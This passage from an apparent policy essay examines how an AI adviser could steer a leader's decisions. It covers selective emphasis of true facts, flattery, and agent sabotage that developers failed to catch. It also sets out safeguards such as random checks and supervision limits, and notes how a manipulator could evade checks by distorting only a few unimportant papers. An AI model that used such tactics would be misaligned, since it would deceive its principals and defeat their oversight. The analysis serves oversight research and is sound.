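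The argument is more convincing about routing and drafting than about flattery. Niu compares AI models that agree too readily with their users to Zhao Gao, a Qin dynasty chancellor who presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed or kept silent, and he later had those who had called it a deer prosecuted. Zhao Gao was forcing others to support his version of the facts over what the emperor could see, whereas a flattering model repeats the user's own version. This can lead to bad decisions, since five flattering briefings would all confirm what the principal already believed, but it gives the adviser little power to change what the principal believes.

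Zhao Gao's test illustrates what a human gatekeeper has to do to make everyone tell the same story. He needed the officials to fear him, and he had to find out in public who would obey. Someone who controlled a single AI system behind all the briefings could make them tell the same story without frightening anyone.

Niu also tests part of the argument with 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. The outcome is whether a public database recorded any AI failure in a country in a given year, and the main predictor is a United Nations index of how far the government has put its services online. As a country's score rose, the database became less likely to record a failure there. If the index runs from 0 to 1, as the United Nations normally reports it, a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of a recorded failure.

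This is weak evidence even for the claim that Niu tests. The result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level in the main model. It is significant at the 5 per cent level in another, but that model uses just six countries and 48 observations. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and accepts that a record showing few failures could mean either that a government hides them or that it has fewer.

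The data also don't measure an adviser's power. The database depends mainly on what journalists and other outsiders report, and the index covers services such as online applications, which a government can offer without using AI to brief anyone. A country's number of recorded failures doesn't show whether its ministers ignore their AI advisers or approve every draft. A more direct test would place known facts in an office's files, have people and AI systems prepare briefings from them, and record which facts reached the decision-maker and whether they changed the decision.

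## What could still limit such an adviser

An AI adviser may be able to write every briefing in a government, but the president will still have time to read only a few of them, which limits the adviser's power to some extent. Giving the president AI tools might limit it further, as might rules about how an office uses AI. Premise 6, that human precedents understate the power such an adviser could have, therefore depends on how much such limits would restrain it.

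### Ten points a day

Suppose a president can take in only ten points a day from written briefings. An adviser that has read 1,000 papers still can't get an eleventh point across, however fast it writes, so it can convey no more points than a human gatekeeper could.

But the adviser can choose the ten points from far more material. Suppose three of the day's 1,000 papers contain a striking fact in favour of the policy the adviser prefers. A human gatekeeper who reads 120 papers at random has a 32 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.88³), while an adviser that reads everything well finds all three.

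The adviser can take advantage of this without lying. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) treats an AI system as an adviser whose aims come from its training. Developers typically judge its answers by how helpful they seem at the time, because the results of the user's decision come later. A system trained this way may overemphasize an option's surprising features, good or bad. The paper gives an example in which a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that states only accurate facts.

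Suppose a proposal has ten features, each as likely to be good as bad, and the adviser tells the president about one. If the adviser always looks for a good feature to report, it will find one unless all ten are bad, which happens once in 1,024 times. The president therefore learns almost nothing from its report. A human adviser with time to examine only two features would fail to find a good one a quarter of the time, so the president would learn a little more from his good news.

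A president who understood this would ignore the adviser's good news, while one who took every fact at face value would be easy to steer. The president's limited reading therefore restricts how much an adviser can convey, but it makes the choice of what to convey more important. This restriction requires no setup, but it leaves the president poorly informed.

### A longer reach for the principal

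A principal could also use AI to find out more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser's real authority is (1 − E)e, where E is the chance that the principal learns the facts and e is the chance that the adviser does. If the adviser always learns them (e = 1), raising E from 0.2 to 0.7 cuts its real authority from 0.8 to 0.3. Halving e instead, with E still at 0.2, would cut it only to 0.4.

The most ambitious plan of this kind comes from business. Dorsey and Botha argue in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* that companies have layers of managers mainly because information has to travel through people. Their first example is the Roman army, in which one man led the eight soldiers who shared a tent, ten of these groups formed a century, and further levels of command led up to a legion of about 5,000. In their view, a leader can manage only three to eight people, so a large organisation needs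 many layers, and each layer slows information down.

Jack Dorsey runs Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. He and Roelof Botha want a "company world model" to do the work of these layers of management. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, plans and discussions leave a record. An AI system would read this record continuously and keep an up-to-date account of what people are building and what is holding them up. Staff could consult it instead of waiting for a manager to pass on the news. Block would have no permanent middle management, though people would still make ethical decisions and handle situations that are new or have very high stakes.

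Dorsey and Botha offer no results from the plan, and they accept that parts of it will probably break before they work. They also have a commercial interest. Botha is a partner at Sequoia, the venture capital firm that published the essay. Munis (2026) reports in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* that Block had laid off 4,000 people, about 40 per cent of its staff, the month before the essay appeared on 31 March. Its shares rose about 3 per cent immediately afterwards. An argument that AI makes managers unnecessary helps to justify those cuts to investors. The essay's claim about three to eight people is less certain than it sounds, since research on span of control has found no such fixed limit.

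A chief executive with a working version of this system could learn about a delayed product in a minute, which would raise E. But each manager it replaced was also a separate route for bad news, and a gatekeeper can suppress a fact far more easily on one route than on ten. If a company replaced ten managers with a single world model, that model would become its main gatekeeper, unless staff could still reach the chief executive in other ways.

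*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes something more modest for the US Congress, an "attention multiplier". Members have little time and few staff, and the agencies they oversee mostly control the records they rely on. Those records can be enormous. When the government revised its air-quality standard for fine particles, it had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

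Under Caputo's proposal, congressional staff could ask an AI system what assumptions a cost estimate relies on, or what alternatives an agency considered. They might learn that a rule's benefits exceed its costs only if the agency puts a certain value on a human life, and see how the conclusion changes at other values. The system could also alert a member to a new rule that reinterprets a law she cares about.

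Caputo suggests that Congress's own support bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office, could build and maintain these tools so that the agencies would not control them. He considers the investment modest compared with the importance of the oversight, but gives no figure. He bases his case on what current models can already do, such as searching and summarising records, rather than on a trial in Congress. He accepts that AI cannot end Congress's shortage of attention or make members oversee an agency they would rather leave alone. A tool that reads an agency's records will also have trouble finding something the agency never wrote down.

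The gain in E may also be an illusion if the principal's tool is the same system as the adviser or shares its bias. If the tool appears to raise E from 0.2 to 0.7 but always repeats the adviser's slant, the principal still learns the facts in only 20 per cent of cases, and the adviser still decides the other 80 per cent. In half of all cases, the principal wrongly believes that she has checked the adviser's account. She might have been better off without the tool, because she would have known that those accounts were unchecked. If half of the apparent gain were real, E would be 0.45 and the adviser's real authority would be 0.55.

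A human adviser may also use AI to keep information from the principal. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who sometimes meets a problem she can't solve. Asking the board for help reveals that she may not be very able, and a tough board will then replace her. AI lets her ask for help in private, so the owners have to make the board more lenient to keep her talking to it.

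In the numerical case that Ferreira and Li use for their graphs, the board is tough with probability 0.5 when there is no AI. If an AI system can solve 20 per cent of the problems that defeat the chief executive, that probability falls to 0.28. If AI then helps the board by the same amount, raising its chance of solving a problem from 60 to 80 per cent, the probability of a tough board recovers only to 0.42. The board would need a success rate of 92 per cent to bring it back to 0.5. Equal gains do not cancel out because a chief executive in less danger of dismissal will work for a smaller bonus, which gives her less reason to want the board's help.

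In this model, using AI to help the board discover the chief executive's problems independently makes no difference, because the owners have already made the board lenient enough that she reports them herself. Ferreira and Li note that independent discovery would help if the board could prove that she had withheld information and penalise her for it. An office where staff regularly hide problems is closer to Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a better-informed principal gains control. Ferreira and Li have no data on real boards, but their model is a good reason to doubt that giving both sides the same technology leaves the balance of power unchanged.

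### Separate systems, open channels and random checks

An office could also design its procedures so that the principal does not depend on one system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human supervisor is not a meaningful control if the evidence is wrong or arrives too late, and that oversight needs "an independent basis for judgment". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that supervisors need their own view of what a system is doing. Neither paper tests a particular rule for a leader's office.

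One safeguard is to give each office a different AI system. The computing is cheap. If one system can read the day's 1,000 papers for $8, five can do it for about $40. Resolving their disagreements is the larger burden. If two systems assess every paper and differ on a tenth of them, someone has to settle 100 cases, which takes five hours at three minutes each. The evidence for this safeguard is mixed, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes and may rely on the same search tool.

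Separate systems would still make it easier to stop using any one of them. Caputo worries that vendors could gain leverage over agencies that depend on their software. He recommends that the government have the right to audit the software, the ability to switch suppliers, and enough in-house expertise to evaluate it. For core functions, he recommends that the government develop its own systems.

A principal could also keep some channels free of AI. She might spend an hour each week with officials who speak from their own knowledge, or read a few letters that no AI system has chosen. An hour is under 2 per cent of the 62.5-hour week worked by the chief executives Porter and Nohria studied. Keeping AI out is harder than finding the time, because an official may know about a subject only from an AI summary. The channel is most useful with people who have seen something themselves, such as an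 ambassador or a prison inspector. Nobody seems to have tested whether leaders with such channels catch more distortions, so the case for them rests mainly on the general advantage of having several independent routes for information.

Random checks are easier to evaluate. Caputo proposes that the White House office that reviews regulations, or an independent body of AI experts, check samples of agencies' AI-written explanations for balance. A president's staff could similarly compare randomly chosen summaries with the originals. An AI adviser should be easier to check than a person in some ways. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work and can feasibly be monitored continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with people.

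If a fraction p of items is distorted, n random checks find at least one distorted item with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty checks take an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes each.

| Share of items distorted | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 18% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

Random checks work well against frequent distortion. If the adviser distorts 5 per cent of summaries every day, 20 daily checks will almost certainly reveal the problem within a week. Checks are much weaker against someone who uses the adviser to distort only a few papers. In an office that handles 1,000 papers a day, 20 checks cover 2 per cent of them. If the adviser distorts only three papers all year, the chance that the staff check any of them is about 6 per cent, even though those three might decide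 whether there is a war.

The office is more likely to catch a distortion if it checks important papers more often. If 20 decision memos arrive each day, staff could compare every one with its sources in the time it takes to do 20 random checks. A manipulator would then have to hide the distortion in a paper that does not look important, such as a routine report that contradicts a memo. Staff should also draw their sample from a list of incoming papers that the adviser does not control. If they sample only from the adviser's summaries, they will miss any paper it left out.

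The checker also has to recognise a distortion. If staff notice only half of the distortions they examine, the 64 per cent chance in the table falls to 40 per cent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the output, yet failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

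Discovering a single error can be more useful with an AI adviser than with human deputies. Caputo argues that correcting one biased official's decision on a benefit claim does little for other people's cases, whereas correcting a shared system improves every case it handles. Similarly, one distorted summary may lead the staff to a fault that affects thousands of other summaries.

An office could also require the adviser to include the best argument against its recommendation. Caputo wants the law to require agencies to present credible alternatives and the strongest arguments for them. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) finds a precedent in administrative law, where procedural requirements help courts and legislators oversee agencies whose expertise they lack. But Caputo also describes how such requirements accumulate until they cause delay and make government harder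 to understand. The air-quality revision took three years to change one number, and a president who must decide in an hour has no time for elaborate procedures.

### How many agents one person can supervise

All these safeguards need people to supervise AI systems, and so would a chief of staff who used many agents as deputies. Research on how many systems one person can supervise began with robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula for "fan-out", the number of similar robots that one operator can run: (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is ten.

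Earlier work cited there found that one person could command eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes another study in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though it also reports that some tasks have no plateau. The formula explains why the number varies so much. If an AI agent can work for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can run five. If it can work for an hour, that person can run 21. But the formula applies only if the operator knows when an agent needs attention.

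The best current figures come from programmers. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 14 experienced developers described how they ran several coding agents at once. Three was the most common number, and each developer's maximum was usually between three and eight, although one described a way to send small, separate jobs to 20 agents. Some practitioners quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) also reported working with three to eight at a time.

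Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and which ones needed help. The average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the number that developers felt they could comfortably supervise in future rose from 2.56 to 4. The developers also completed tasks 63 per cent faster, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They did not have to review the code, so the experiment measured how many agents people could keep busy rather than how many they could check.

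A survey of 1,488 US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside points to a similar number. According to The Decoder, workers rated their own productivity highest when they used three AI tools at once, and their ratings fell when they used more than four. Those who had to supervise AI closely reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the people most at risk of this strain were often enthusiastic early adopters. These are self-reports, and using several tools is not quite the same as supervising several agents.

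A person can look after far more machines if the machines ask for help only when they need it. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless vehicles, or one for every 43, although the whole fleet is unlikely to be on the road at once. Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the driverless-car industry for "a stunning lack of transparency" about its remote assistants, so outsiders have trouble judging how well this works. Waiting for requests for help would also be a poor way to supervise an AI adviser. A car can detect a blocked road and ask for help, but an adviser may not detect its own bias, and one set up to mislead could not be relied on to report it.

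Even one agent is difficult to supervise closely because agents write much faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite rates of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents and about 5.3 for an adult reader. At those rates, an hour of one agent's output takes between six and nine hours to read. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even with explicit warnings, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

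Supervising agents can be exhausting even when they are useful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83 per cent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but half of all 203 respondents said this and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can review. Reviewers start to approve requests by reflex and may gradually lose the skills to judge them, perhaps long before anything visibly fails.

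More capable agents do not necessarily solve this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) draws on research showing that more automation usually improves routine performance and lets one person supervise more, but also leaves operators less aware of what is happening and worse at recovering when the automation fails. After years of accurate briefings, a president's staff could be unprepared to catch a serious error.

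Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To make both 76 per cent reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. In an office that handles 1,000 papers a day, that would mean reviewing 96 more papers, or eight more hours of work at five minutes each. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the burden of oversight can undermine the main reason for using such agents, their ability to work on their own.

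None of these figures establishes how many AI advisers one official could safely oversee. Tomašev and colleagues consider this an open question and expect the number to depend on the goal, the field, the cost and the stakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or relies on artificial tasks. Unlike programmers, who can run their code to see whether it works, a president's staff can't rerun a foreign policy to find out whether a briefing was fair.

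A small span of control would limit a chief of staff who wanted to steer the president through dozens of agents, because he could not check that they all followed his instructions. But it would equally limit the people trying to catch him, and it would not restrain a bias that nobody chose.

One proposed remedy is to let AI do some of the supervising. *OrchVis* (2025) recommends an "orchestration agent" that directs the other agents and summarizes their detailed reports for a person. But AI managers seem to have limits too. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), results on one set of programming tasks improved when an AI manager's team grew from two agents to four, but declined when it grew to eight. Even an AI manager without such limits would leave the human supervisor relying on its summaries, with the same reasons to worry about what it left out.
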